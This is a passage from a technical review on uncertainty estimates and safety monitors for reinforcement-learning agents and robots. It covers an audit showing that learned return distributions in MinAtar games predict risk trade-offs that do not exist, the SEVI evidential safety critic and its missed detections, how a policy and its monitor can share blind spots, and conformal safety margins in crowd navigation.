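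They propose varying several parameters together and choosing the ranges automatically. Both would cover more changes, but only to parameters already in the simulation. If the variance never falls below the threshold, they attribute this to the simulation or the recordings rather than to their method, and advise stopping to revise those inputs. That advice is sensible, but it doesn't help when the variance is low in an unfamiliar environment, because the policy then passes the check.

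Detectors based on prediction error avoid part of this problem because they learn only from normal data. Nasvytis and colleagues also tried to keep DEXTER from depending on any particular anomaly, by giving it a broad set of statistics. But they still had to choose which statistics to calculate, just as the designers of the prediction-error detectors had to choose how far ahead to predict. DEXTER performed poorly on Ant with altered parameters but well on Ant with perturbed actions, which suggests how much such choices can matter.

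## An audit of learned return distributions against real outcomes

*Auditing the Risk Claims of Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Prasad, 2026) tested whether an agent's learned return distributions match what happens in the games it trained on, which is a more basic requirement than detecting changed dynamics. Nothing in these tests was novel, and the distributions are supposed to describe aleatoric uncertainty, not epistemic. The results still matter for novel scenarios, because an agent has far more data on familiar situations than on unfamiliar ones. If its distributions contain risks that don't exist in a game it has played for three million steps, there is little reason to trust them in a situation it has never met.

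### Why a learned distribution may be wrong

Training does not compare the learned distribution with complete returns. Rowland, Munos and colleagues (2023), in *An Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning*, describe what happens instead when an agent represents each distribution by a set of quantiles. The agent receives a reward $R$, arrives in a new state $X'$, and forms the target

$$R + \gamma\,\theta_j(X')$$

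where $\theta_j(X')$ is one of its own quantiles for the new state. With a step size of $\alpha$, the quantile at level $\tau$ then moves up by $\alpha\tau$ if the target lies above it, and down by $\alpha(1-\tau)$ if the target lies below. For $\tau = 0.1$, these movements balance when a tenth of the targets lie below the quantile. But if the quantiles for the new state are too far apart, so are the targets, and the error passes to the state before. Rowland and colleagues proved that the quantiles converge when the number of states is finite, though not necessarily to those of the true returns.

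High scores don't show that the distributions are accurate either. An agent that always picks the action with the highest mean can play well even if the spread around that mean is wrong. *A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Lyle, Castro and Bellemare, 2019) proved that in many simple settings, agents that learn whole distributions behave exactly like agents that learn only averages. *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) adds that the variance of a single network's quantiles is a biased estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, because uncertainty about the network's weights also affects it.

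### When two actions differ in risk

Prasad looked for states in which the network predicts a risk trade-off between the two actions with the highest means. There is a trade-off if one action has better bad outcomes and the other has better good outcomes, so that a cautious agent and a bold one might choose differently. The excess Wasserstein gap measures its size:

$$\Delta_x = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\theta_i(a_1) - \theta_i(a_2)| \;-\; |\mu_1 - \mu_2|$$

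Here $\theta_i(a_1)$ and $\theta_i(a_2)$ are the $i$-th of $N$ quantiles for the two actions, in ascending order, and $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the means. The sum is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance between matching quantiles. Subtracting the difference in means removes the part due to one action being better on average.

Take three actions, each with four equally likely returns:

| Action | Returns | Mean |
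|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 |
| B | 2, 4, 6, 9 | 5.25 |
| C | 5, 6, 7, 10 | 7 |

Between A and B, the quantiles differ by 3, 1, 1 and 4, an average of 2.25. The means differ by 0.25, so the excess is 2. Between A and C, the quantiles differ by 0, 1, 2 and 5, an average of 2. The means also differ by 2, so the excess is zero. C is less predictable than A, but it is at least as good at every quantile, so even the most cautious agent has no reason to prefer A.

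The measure misses errors that affect both actions equally. If the network wrongly gave A and C the same wide distribution, the excess would be zero. A monitor that triggers on the spread itself would react to this error, so the audit tests only part of what such a monitor relies on.

### Two thousand futures for each action

Prasad trained 33 agents on Breakout, Seaquest and Asterix from *MinAtar* (2019), a set of simplified Atari games on a 10 by 10 grid. The games have some randomness, such as objects that appear at random and a 10 per cent chance that the game repeats the agent's last action instead of carrying out the new one. Fifteen agents used QR-DQN, which learns 51 quantiles. Nine used C51, the method with 51 fixed returns, and nine used IQN, which can compute a quantile at any level.

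For each agent, the audit collected 2,000 different states from play and ranked them by predicted excess. It then tested 49 of them from across the ranking, including 14 from the top 2 per cent. For each of the two actions, it restored a saved copy of the game, forced the agent to take that action, and let the agent play on as usual. It repeated this 2,000 times per action and calculated the excess from the actual returns.

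A trade-off counts as confirmed if this actual excess is clearly larger than chance would produce. To measure what chance produces, Prasad split the returns for a single action into random halves and calculated the excess between them. A predicted excess counts as refuted if it is larger than the 97.5th percentile of the values obtained by resampling the returns. Both tests correct for the large number of states. Many predictions are neither confirmed nor refuted. If sampling noise alone could produce an excess of 0.03, for example, the test can refute a predicted excess of 0.18 but not one of 0.02.

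Two earlier versions of the audit gave convincing but wrong results. In one, copying the game also copied its random number generator, so all the rollouts from a copy replayed the same future, and every predicted risk looked false. The mistake was discovered because a game with random events seemed perfectly predictable. Giving each copy a new random seed fixes it.

The other mistake, using a fixed threshold of 0.05, had the opposite effect. Two samples from the same distribution differ by chance, so their excess is above zero even when there is no trade-off. With 200 rollouts in one highly variable Breakout state, the excess from noise alone averaged about 0.07 and exceeded 0.22 in 5% of cases. The fixed threshold had therefore "confirmed" two-thirds of the predictions. The final audit uses 2,000 rollouts, which reduces the noise by a factor of about 3.2 because noise shrinks with the square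 root of the number of rollouts. It still needs a separate threshold for each state, and it can typically detect trade-offs of about 0.07 or more.

### Most of the predicted trade-offs did not exist

The table gives the share of predictions in the top 2 per cent that the rollouts refuted.

| Algorithm | Breakout | Seaquest | Asterix |
|---|---|---|---|
| QR-DQN | 84% | 84% | 66% |
| C51 | 81% | 95% | 57% |
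| IQN | 64% | 79% | 40% |

After correction for multiple tests, the rollouts confirmed none of the trade-offs in the 1,617 states tested. The correlation between predicted and actual excess was between −0.11 and 0.08 for every combination of algorithm and game.

The clearest errors occurred in Breakout after the ball could no longer be recovered. All 2,000 futures then gave the same return, but the network still predicted wide distributions that differed between the two actions, with an excess of up to 0.44. A fifth of the strongest QR-DQN predictions in Breakout were made in such states.

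The high refutation rates are less damning than they look. Prasad shuffled the QR-DQN predictions among the tested states of each run, which removed any connection between the predictions and the outcomes in those states. The rollouts refuted 81 per cent of the strongest shuffled predictions, compared with 79 per cent of the real ones. A high rate is therefore expected from any network that makes large predictions in games with few real trade-offs. The rate falls lower down the ranking because small predictions are hard to refute. Correlations this close to zero also don't support the stronger claim, made in one of the paper's headings, that confidence "anti-correlates with truth".

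The correlations also have a weakness. If the true excess is near zero in every state, the measured differences between states are mostly sampling noise, which even a perfect network could not predict. Prasad concedes that these games may contain few real trade-offs and puts more weight on the refutations, which are good evidence that the networks predict risks where there are none. But these games provide little evidence about whether the same networks would miss a real risk.

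The false spread could still be useful as a novelty signal if it were epistemic uncertainty, but the results make this unlikely. Epistemic uncertainty should fall with more data, but the strongest predicted trade-offs grew during training in all 15 QR-DQN runs. In Breakout, the refutation rate was 81 per cent after 500,000 steps and 83 per cent after 3 million, while the average score rose from 8.6 to 14.4. The false trade-offs were also specific to each network. When four other networks trained on the same game evaluated the same state, they typically reproduced only about 4 per cent of a strong prediction's size.

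Prasad also audited two published agents trained on full Atari games. In Breakout, the rollouts refuted all 14 of the strongest predictions. In Seaquest, where the predictions were much smaller, they refuted 2 of 14. These agents had trained on deterministic versions of the games, so the spread in their predicted returns could not have come from randomness in the game. New agents trained on full Atari games with randomly repeated actions did not reach competitive scores within the available computing budget, so the audit doesn't yet cover large games that are random in training.

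### A corridor with real gambles

An audit may fail to confirm any learned return distribution because its method cannot confirm even an accurate one. To check for this, Prasad built a ten-step corridor. At each step, the agent can take a guaranteed reward of 0.5 or gamble on a coin toss that pays $0.5 + g$ or $0.5 - g$. The two options have the same mean, so if nothing after the toss is random, the excess is exactly $g$. The agent can see the value of $g$ for every step.

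QR-DQN agents trained on this corridor passed the same audit easily. The rollouts confirmed a trade-off in 143 of 147 states, and the other four had no gamble. The correlation between predicted and actual excess was 0.92. In a version with much smaller gambles, the rollouts confirmed 96 to 100 per cent of the real trade-offs at every size down to $g = 0.05$, and the correlation was 0.89. However, the networks underestimated the trade-offs. Where $g$ was 0.4, the predicted excess averaged 0.165 and the actual excess averaged 0.35.

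The audit can therefore detect real risks, and the same kind of network can learn them. But learning is easy in the corridor, because the agent sees the size of each gamble and receives the reward at once. In traffic, the risk of a manoeuvre may depend on what another driver does several seconds later. Prasad acknowledges that when faint risks depend on how a game unfolds, there is no known correct answer to check the estimates against.

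### Choosing the safer action

A false trade-off does harm only if it changes a decision, so the audit also tested the choices the predictions would lead to. In each state, the safer action is the one with the higher CVaR, here the average of the worst 10 per cent of returns. The test used only states where the network predicted a strong trade-off and the rollouts showed a clear difference in CVaR. It compared choosing by the network's predicted CVaR with choosing by its predicted mean.

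| Algorithm | Game | Safer action chosen, by CVaR | By mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| QR-DQN | Breakout | 81% | 44% |
| QR-DQN | Seaquest | 34% | 63% |
| QR-DQN | Asterix | 52% | 48% |
| C51 | Breakout | 65% | 71% |
| C51 | Seaquest | 28% | 56% |
| C51 | Asterix | 36% | 57% |

With QR-DQN, the predicted CVaR was a good guide in Breakout but worse than chance in Seaquest. IQN was also good in Breakout, at 79 per cent, but close to chance in Seaquest. C51 did worse than the mean in all three games. Prasad found no rule for deciding in advance when to rely on the predictions. The samples are small, however. The QR-DQN result for Seaquest comes from 35 states, and the evidence that it is worse than chance is fairly weak ($p = 0.045$), though it is stronger for the worst 25 per cent of returns ($p = 0.0008$).

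The good result in Breakout is consistent with the refuted trade-offs, because one action can be safer than another without any trade-off between them. This happens when it is better at every quantile, as C is better than A in the earlier example. The network's low quantiles may then identify the safer action correctly even if the rest of the distribution is wrong.

Other results are also mixed. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that an agent which picked actions by their learned CVaR followed a noisy policy and did worse than a risk-averse agent without learned distributions. One reason is that a return distribution describes returns under the agent's old policy, and choosing actions by CVaR changes that policy. But the risk-averse truck at the blind intersection had far fewer collisions in sparse traffic than the ordinary one, so its learned distributions must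 have contained some usable information about risk.

### Ensembles and risk-averse training

Prasad tried to repair the predictions in several ways. One was to train QR-DQN agents that used CVaR instead of the mean to choose actions and form targets. Another was to average the quantiles of five networks that learned from the same experience. The table gives the share of the strongest predictions that the rollouts refuted.

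| Agent | Breakout | Seaquest | Asterix |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network from the ensemble | 95% | 100% | 95% |
| Average of five networks | 81% | 98% | 57% |
| Risk-averse agent | 98% | 95% | 88% |

Averaging helps because the false trade-offs differ between networks. If one network predicts a wide distribution for the left action and another predicts a wide one for the right action, these errors partly cancel. But averaging can't add information that none of the networks has. Averaging led to 8 confirmed trade-offs in Breakout and none in the other games. Risk-averse training still builds its targets from the network's own quantiles, so a false tail can affect both the choice of action and the next round of targets.

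Disagreement between separately trained networks did not help identify the false predictions either. Among the strongest predictions, it scored 0.48 at separating refuted from unrefuted ones, where guessing scores 0.5. This test is hard because none of the unrefuted predictions was a confirmed trade-off.

Prasad suspects that the problem comes from training on the network's own predictions while the policy keeps changing, because all three algorithms do this. An experiment in which QR-DQN networks received extra training on actual returns only partly supports this explanation. In states left out of the extra training, the average distance between predicted and actual distributions fell from 2.13 to 1.12, but the share of refuted trade-offs rose from 25 to 33 per cent. A trade-off is a small difference between two distributions, so it can stay wrong even when both distributions improve.

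### Miscalibrated or uninformative

A signal can be wrong in a way that a correction can fix, or it can lack the information altogether. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) describes how to separate the two by splitting a forecast's average score into three parts. For scores where lower is better, such as the Brier score,

$$\text{score} = \text{uncertainty} - \text{discrimination} + \text{miscalibration}$$

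Uncertainty depends only on how variable the outcomes are. Discrimination measures how well the forecast separates cases with different risks, and miscalibration measures how far its predicted probabilities are from the actual frequencies.

Suppose half of a robot's encounters with pedestrians carry no risk of collision and the other half carry a risk of 20 per cent. The overall collision rate is 10 per cent, so the uncertainty is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09.

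| Forecast | Safe encounters | Risky encounters | Discrimination | Miscalibration | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the average | 10% | 10% | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Twice the true risk | 0% | 40% | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| The same, halved | 0% | 20% | 0.01 | 0 | 0.08 |

The forecast that always gives the average is perfectly calibrated but useless as an alarm, because it never changes. The forecast that doubles the risk scores worse, but halving its numbers makes it the best of the three, whereas no such correction can help the constant forecast. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) makes the general point that calibration does not show whether a forecast's information is valuable. *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks* (Levi et al., 2019) reports that a common definition of calibration poorly distinguishes informative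 from uninformative uncertainty. It instead groups predictions with similar uncertainty and compares each group's predicted uncertainty with its actual errors.

Checks that average over many states can miss the same problem. *Stein Variational Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the spread of learned distributions with that of actual returns, and measures how often returns fall within the central 80 per cent of the predicted range. Such checks are useful, but a network could have the right overall coverage even if its ranges are too wide in safe states and too narrow in dangerous ones.

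To test whether the game-playing networks were miscalibrated or uninformative, Prasad used some of the tested states to fit the best correction that preserves the order of the predictions, then applied it to the rest. In the corridor, the corrected predictions retained 98–99 per cent of the real trade-offs. In the three games, the correction reduced the refutation rate from 65–82 per cent to 11–37 per cent, but only by shrinking the strongest predictions to 12–22 per cent of their original size. Prasad concludes that the game-playing networks are uninformative.

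That conclusion is right about using the predictions to judge trade-offs in these games, but it may be weaker evidence about the networks than it seems. Where there are no real trade-offs, shrinking any network's predictions towards zero is the best correction. A stronger test would need a game that resembles these three but has known risks.

### Adapting the audit to novel scenarios

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) introduced HackAtari, which changes values in the memory of Atari games to produce more than 224 variations. In Freeway, for example, a chicken has to cross a busy road, and in one variation all the cars stand still. Most variations make the game no harder for people, but every kind of agent tested, including C51, scored lower on them overall. An audit could run the same agents in the original and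 changed games and check whether their uncertainty estimates changed along with their errors.

Ranking states by predicted risk is a good way to find false alarms but not missed detections, which occur in states where the estimate is low. To find missed detections, researchers should choose states at random or by how badly the rollouts turn out, and only then look at the estimate.

Researchers would also need a different comparison for epistemic uncertainty. Rollouts measure the randomness of the game, so they don't supply a true value for an ensemble's disagreement. But they do give the actual mean return of each action, so researchers can check whether the networks disagree more where their predictions are further from that mean.

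A researcher can also restart a simulation from the same moment under different rules. For the cart with oiled bearings, they could save the simulation when the cart starts to brake, then run it once with the old friction and once with the new. The value variance at the restart is the same in both runs, so the difference between their outcomes shows how much danger the variance does not reflect.

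Running 2,000 rollouts for each of the MIT robot's 11 movements would take 22,000 rollouts for every moment tested. Each set of 2,000 would measure a collision risk of 20 per cent with a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points. The audit would also need a control in which the estimate is known to rise, an unchanged copy of the simulation to show how much the results vary by chance, and a simulator that can save and restore its complete state.

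## What missed detections mean for a deployed safety monitor

A monitor on a working robot has one chance to detect danger, just before the robot acts, whereas an audit in simulation can restart the same moment thousands of times. In *SEVI*, Shithil and Liu (2026) built a monitor of this kind for robot arms that learn by trial and error, and tested it on two simulated tasks and one task on a real arm. When conditions changed, it had the best balanced accuracy of the methods they compared on all three tasks, but it still missed between 27 and 52 per cent of the unsafe attempts.

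### Risk and evidence in one pass

SEVI places a safety critic between the policy and the robot. For each action the policy proposes, the critic estimates the risk of an eventual violation, such as a dropped part or excessive force, and how uncertain that estimate is. If either number reaches its threshold, a recovery policy takes over and moves the robot back to a safer position. The recovery policy learned from recordings of people steering the robot out of near-failures by remote control.

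The critic learns risk much as other agents learn action values. Its training target is 1 if a violation occurs. Otherwise, the target is the critic's own risk estimate for the next state, multiplied by a discount factor. The critic computes an unbounded score $z$ and then converts it to a probability.

An ordinary critic would output only its best guess of $z$. SEVI uses evidential learning, in which a single network learns to output a whole distribution over possible answers. Its version for continuous quantities comes from *Deep Evidential Regression* (2019). The critic outputs four numbers for each state and action: $m$ is the best guess of $z$, $\nu$ acts like the number of earlier measurements behind that guess, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe how noisy those measurements were. The risk and the epistemic uncertainty $u$ follow directly:

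$$\text{risk} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}, \qquad u = \frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha-1)}$$

If $m = -2$, the risk is 12 per cent. With $\alpha = 3$, $\beta = 0.8$ and $\nu = 2$, the uncertainty is 0.2. If the evidence $\nu$ falls to 0.5, the uncertainty rises to 0.8 while the risk stays at 12 per cent. On the real arm, the thresholds were 0.65 for risk and 0.45 for uncertainty, so only the lower-evidence case would trigger the recovery policy.

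One pass through this critic took 2.6 milliseconds on the real arm, compared with 8.2 for an ensemble. The arm takes ten actions per second, so either would have been fast enough.

### More accurate, but quieter when it mattered

In the simulated Block Plucking task, the robot pulls the middle block out of a stack of three without toppling it. In Transport Nut, also simulated, it carries a square nut to a peg. In USB Insertion, a real arm plugs in a connector next to a circuit board. Shithil and Liu changed the appearance and layout of the simulated tasks. In the real task, they added distracting objects and rearranged cables.

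The metric is balanced accuracy, which averages the share of unsafe attempts the monitor flags and the share of safe attempts it leaves alone. Random guessing scores 0.5. The results below compare the monitor with a point-estimate critic, which predicts risk without estimating uncertainty.

| Task | Conditions | Balanced accuracy, point estimate | Balanced accuracy, SEVI | Unsafe attempts SEVI missed | Safe attempts SEVI flagged |
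|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block Plucking | Familiar | 0.85 | 0.93 | 8% | 6% |
| Block Plucking | Changed | 0.66 | 0.80 | 27% | 12% |
| Transport Nut | Familiar | 0.52 | 0.75 | 34% | 17% |
| Transport Nut | Changed | 0.49 | 0.65 | 52% | 17% |
| USB Insertion | Familiar | 0.70 | 0.84 | 18% | 14% |
| USB Insertion | Changed | 0.58 | 0.74 | 43% | 9% |

If the uncertainty estimate rose with novelty, alarms should become more frequent under changed conditions, even in safe attempts. In Block Plucking, false alarms rose from 6 to 12 per cent, but the share of unsafe attempts that the monitor flagged fell from 92 to 73 per cent. In USB Insertion, alarms became rarer in both safe and unsafe attempts. The drop in false alarms from 14 to 9 per cent could be chance, but misses more than doubled.

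Shithil and Liu also tested their critic without the uncertainty trigger. On the changed USB task, that version missed 46 per cent of unsafe attempts and flagged 36 per cent of safe ones. The full version missed 43 per cent and flagged 9 per cent. If everything else stays the same, adding a second trigger cannot reduce the number of alarms, so the two versions must have differed in some other way, probably in their risk thresholds. On this task, the full version mainly raised fewer false alarms and caught only slightly more unsafe attempts.

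The effect on training was clearer. During three hours of learning on the real arm, the robot caused an average of 15 unsafe events with the full monitor, 32 when only predicted risk could trigger recovery, and 56 with no recovery policy. Shithil and Liu do not claim zero violations. Fifteen events in three hours is one every 12 minutes, which may be tolerable for a robot that plugs in connectors but not for one that moves among people.

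### Doubts about evidential uncertainty

The training loss may not be able to determine how much evidence the network has. Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*, point out that the part of the loss that measures fit depends on $\beta$ and $\nu$ only through the width of the predicted distribution, which contains the factor $\beta(1+\nu)/\nu$. Many pairs of values give the same width. Here are three, with $\alpha = 3$:

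| $\nu$ | $\beta$ | $\beta(1+\nu)/\nu$ | Epistemic uncertainty $u$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 1.2 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 1.2 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.109 | 1.2 | 0.55 |

All three fit the data equally well, but only the last would trigger SEVI's alarm in USB Insertion.

Another term in the loss penalises evidence wherever the prediction is wrong, which pushes $\nu$ down fastest where errors are large. Meinert and colleagues found that errors early in training largely determine how low $\nu$ ends up, so the uncertainty mostly reflects how quickly the network learned each region. In their test, a network trained on a simple curve between −4 and 4 did give high uncertainty outside that range. They call the method a heuristic with decent results in practice, and conclude that only relative changes in its uncertainty are meaningful.

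SEVI compares the uncertainty with a fixed threshold, which Shithil and Liu chose using 50 successful and 50 failed attempts. It therefore has the usual weakness of a threshold set under familiar conditions. They also trained the critic on 10, 50 and 100 per cent of 200 recordings from one region where USB insertion fails. Its uncertainty fell as the data increased, which often doesn't happen with a fixed dropout rate. This shows that the estimate responds to the amount of data about a known kind of failure.

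Evidential classifiers may not even pass that test. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (Shen, Ryu and colleagues, 2024) derives what a wide class of these classifiers learns if training succeeds perfectly. For a classifier with two possible outcomes, the result implies that the total evidence for any familiar input is $2 + c$, where $c$ is a constant the designer chooses through the loss. With $c = 10$, the network would report 12 units of evidence whether it had trained on a hundred examples or a million. In the versions that don't train on unfamiliar examples, the loss also sets no target for unfamiliar inputs. Shen and colleagues conclude that when these methods work, they work as detectors of unfamiliar inputs, even though they estimate uncertainty poorly. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*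 (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) extends the criticism to regression and counts. It notes that ranking inputs by novelty requires only relative uncertainty, and finds that the absolute values don't represent epistemic uncertainty faithfully.

Detection is not guaranteed either. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, compared many methods on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and tested how well they detected images from other collections. The two evidential methods were among the worst, while an ensemble clearly outperformed a single ordinary network. Carlotti, Gligić and Farahi (2026), in *Density-Informed Pseudo-Counts for Calibrated Evidential Deep Learning*, argue that standard evidential classifiers mix up epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, which makes them systematically overconfident on out-of-distribution inputs. They propose estimating separately how common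 each input was in training. This should help with strange images but not with black ice, where the input is common.

Most of this evidence comes from classifiers, whereas SEVI's critic predicts a continuous score. The critic also had higher balanced accuracy than an ensemble in all six comparisons. These results support using the critic for tasks like the three in the study, but they are a weak basis for trusting evidential uncertainty in a new setting.

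### A hundred novel trips in a hundred thousand

Detection rates are of little use in judging a monitor's value unless we also know how often novel situations occur. Suppose a delivery robot makes 100,000 trips, and 100 of them include something novel that matters. The monitor detects 80 per cent of these and raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of ordinary trips.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
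| Novel trips | 80 | 20 |
| Ordinary trips | 4,995 | 94,905 |

Only one alarm in 63 is genuine. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but increase the 20 misses. Suppose a lower threshold detects 95 per cent of novel trips and flags 20 per cent of ordinary ones. It catches 15 more novel trips but adds 14,985 false alarms, or about 1,000 for each extra detection. If each alarm makes the robot pause for ten seconds, a thousand of them take up less than three hours of robot time, a small loss if the extra detection prevents a serious injury. The same threshold may be impractical if every alarm requires a person to take over.

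The absence of an alarm is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. One trip in 1,000 is novel overall, compared with about one in 4,700 of those with no alarm, so the absence of an alarm makes novelty only about five times less likely.

Misses are also hard to find afterwards. False alarms leave a record that staff can check, but the 20 missed trips are among nearly 95,000 that look normal in the log. Reviewers would have to examine about 14,000 of those trips (15 per cent) to find three misses on average. An operator may first learn of a miss from an accident.

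Testing before deployment has a similar limit. If a monitor detects all of 50 novel test cases, its true miss rate could still be as high as 5.8 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 1 per cent would take about 300 detections without a miss. These bounds apply only to novel situations like those in the test, which the designer had to think of in advance.

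### When the policy and the monitor share a blind spot

A missed detection does harm only if the policy also makes a mistake. Suppose it makes a dangerous error on 10 per cent of novel trips, and the monitor misses 20 per cent of them. It is tempting to multiply the two rates and expect both to fail on 2 per cent of novel trips. But the correct formula is

$$P(\text{both fail}) = P(\text{error}) \times P(\text{miss} \mid \text{error})$$

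and the miss rate among the policy's errors can differ from the miss rate among novel trips in general. The same two figures are compatible with very different results:

| How errors and misses are related | Novel trips on which both fail, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| They never coincide | 0 |
| Independent | 2 |
| Weakly related (correlation 0.2) | 4.4 |
| Every error is also a miss | 10 |

In the last case, the monitor has detected 80 of the 100 novel trips and prevented no accidents.

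There are good reasons to expect some overlap. A monitor that reads the policy's own features can't respond to anything those features omit, as the CoinRun example showed. Separate networks trained on the same recordings may have the same gaps. Even a monitor with its own network and training data can share a camera with the policy.

The fallback can also fail in the same positions as the monitor. SEVI's recovery policy learned partly from human demonstrations and partly from a reward equal to minus the critic's predicted risk. If the critic wrongly predicts that a position is safe, it may fail to raise an alarm there, and the recovery policy may have learned to steer towards that position. The reward also does not include the critic's uncertainty, so it does not discourage the recovery policy from entering poorly understood positions.

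The miss rates that Shithil and Liu report are more useful here than an ordinary novelty detection score, because they count only attempts that turned out unsafe. At the USB task's miss rate of 43 per cent, the monitor would miss about four of the policy's ten errors.

### Designs that relax when the estimate is low

A designer may also use uncertainty estimates to reduce caution. If the learned policy is fast and the fallback is slow, the designer may let the learned policy act wherever the estimate is low. If the estimate then fails to rise in a novel scenario, the robot loses the protection the fallback would have given it.

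Rana, Dasagi and colleagues (2021), in *Zero-Shot Uncertainty-Aware Deployment of Simulation Trained Policies on Real-World Robots*, combined an ensemble of learned policies with a handcrafted controller. Each side proposes an action $\mu$ with a variance $\sigma^2$, and the robot's action is centred on a weighted average:

$$\mu = \frac{\mu_{\text{learned}}\,\sigma^2_{\text{hand}} + \mu_{\text{hand}}\,\sigma^2_{\text{learned}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{hand}} + \sigma^2_{\text{learned}}}$$

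The proposal with the lower variance has more influence on the robot's speed. Suppose the learned policies propose 0.25 m/s, while the handcrafted controller proposes a stop with a variance of 0.01. If the learned variance is 0.04, the robot moves at an average of 0.05 m/s. If the learned policies are wrong but agree closely, with a variance of 0.0025, the robot's average speed is 0.20 m/s.

In a cluttered office, the learned policy alone collided on both test routes. The handcrafted controller completed them in 274 and 277 seconds, and the combination of the two took 135 and 117 seconds without a collision. The variance of Rana and colleagues' ensemble evidently rose in enough of the right places on those two routes, but the formula offers no protection where the variance doesn't rise.

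Suppose that, on the 100 novel trips described earlier, a cautious controller would make a dangerous error on 2 per cent and the learned policy on 10 per cent. A system that switches to the cautious controller whenever the monitor raises an alarm would use it on 80 trips. It would use the learned policy on the other 20, where the uncertainty estimate stays flat.

| System | Dangerous errors on 100 novel trips |
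|---|---|
| Always cautious | 2 |
| Always learned | 10 |
| Switching, misses independent of errors | 1.6 + 2 = 3.6 |
| Switching, every learned error is a miss | 1.6 + 10 = 11.6 |

If the monitor and the learned policy fail independently, switching between policies is much safer than using the learned policy alone, but less safe than always using the cautious one. If their failures coincide, switching is less safe than using either policy alone. The monitor then hands control to the cautious policy on the 80 trips that the learned policy would have managed, and leaves the learned policy in charge on the ten it gets wrong. A company that adopts a faster policy because it has a monitor should therefore compare the new system with the cautious one it replaces.

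The Uncertain Safety Critic relaxes caution during training. Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe But Not Sorry*, wanted to improve on critics that exaggerate the cost of actions everywhere, which makes an agent timid and slows its learning. Their method concentrates the exaggeration where the critic is uncertain. It estimates this uncertainty $u$ from how strongly an example would change the critic, given the other examples in the batch, and weights the conservative term by

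$$w = \log(1+u) \times \begin{cases} 2 & \text{if the predicted cost is above average} \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

When the uncertainty is $u = 9$ and the predicted cost is high, the weight is 4.6. If the critic underestimates both, with $u = 0.1$ and a low predicted cost, the weight falls to 0.095, about a fiftieth of that. A critic that underestimates both a danger and its own uncertainty therefore loses most of the pessimism that could have corrected its estimate.

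In six simulated tasks, this method usually balanced reward and safety better than uniform pessimism. In CarButton2, where a car has to press buttons while avoiding hazards, reward rose from 6.45 to 7.69 and safety cost fell slightly, from 6.49 to 6.32. In CarButton1, reward also rose, but safety cost increased from 5.57 to 6.01. These differences in cost are small compared with the variation between results. Bethell and colleagues did not test the trained agents in unfamiliar conditions, so their results don't show whether the reduced pessimism causes harm there.

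### Conformal bounds in a changing crowd

Conformal prediction measures how wrong earlier predictions were and sets a margin large enough to cover most of those errors, so it doesn't need the network's own uncertainty estimate. The basic version assumes that future errors will resemble past ones. That assumption fails when pedestrians change their behaviour, so researchers in crowd navigation use versions that adjust the margin as the robot moves.

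Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling*, predict each pedestrian's next positions and put a circle around each prediction. After every step, they update the radius $\hat\delta$:

$$\hat\delta \leftarrow \hat\delta + \gamma\,(\text{err} - \alpha)$$

Here err is 1 if the pedestrian ended up outside the circle and 0 otherwise, $\alpha$ is the share of predictions the designer allows to miss, and $\gamma$ is the step size. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.1$ metres, each miss enlarges the radius by 9 centimetres and each success shrinks it by 1 centimetre, so the radius settles where about one prediction in ten misses.

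This margin would respond if a pedestrian was predicted to turn but refused to step aside. But like other detectors based on prediction error, it responds only after the error. Suppose the radius is 0.25 metres and the errors suddenly grow to 0.8 metres. The radius needs seven updates to catch up, which takes 1.75 seconds at four updates per second. A person running at 2 m/s covers 3.5 metres in that time. A larger step size makes the margin adjust faster but also fluctuate more, so Yao and colleagues run several step sizes at once and favour those that have recently worked best.

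Their robot learned to cross a simulated 12-by-12-metre space with 20 pedestrians. The researchers then changed the pedestrians. The table gives the share of trips with a collision for three robots with the same network design. The first received no uncertainty estimates, and the second received the radii as inputs. The third also received the radii, and its training limited how far it could intrude into the circles.

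| Pedestrians | No estimates | Radii as inputs | Radii and limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 7.33% | 5.92% | 2.93% |
| One in five can move at 2 m/s | 25.81% | 23.04% | 12.75% |
| A different avoidance rule | 4.32% | 2.59% | 1.04% |
| Walking in groups | 28.93% | 16.88% | 5.71% |

With fast pedestrians, giving the network the radii barely reduced collisions, while the limit on intrusions halved them. The robot needed guidance on how to act on the uncertainty. The limit also lengthened its trips from 13 seconds to about 18. The different avoidance rule made the task easier for every learned robot in the study, another sign that a change in behaviour is not always dangerous.

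One collision in every eight trips is still far too many for a real robot. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their method reduces the effect of unfamiliar conditions but does not eliminate it.

### What a long-run guarantee leaves out

Guo, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *CoCoNav*, use a similar margin and prove a limit on how often their robot comes too close to someone. The robot plans a route and checks it against the margins. If the route fails the check, the robot tries a set of slower or turning movements, and if none of those passes either, it brakes. Over $T$ steps, the share of steps on which the robot is too close is at most

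$$\delta + r_T + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}(B_t + N_t)$$

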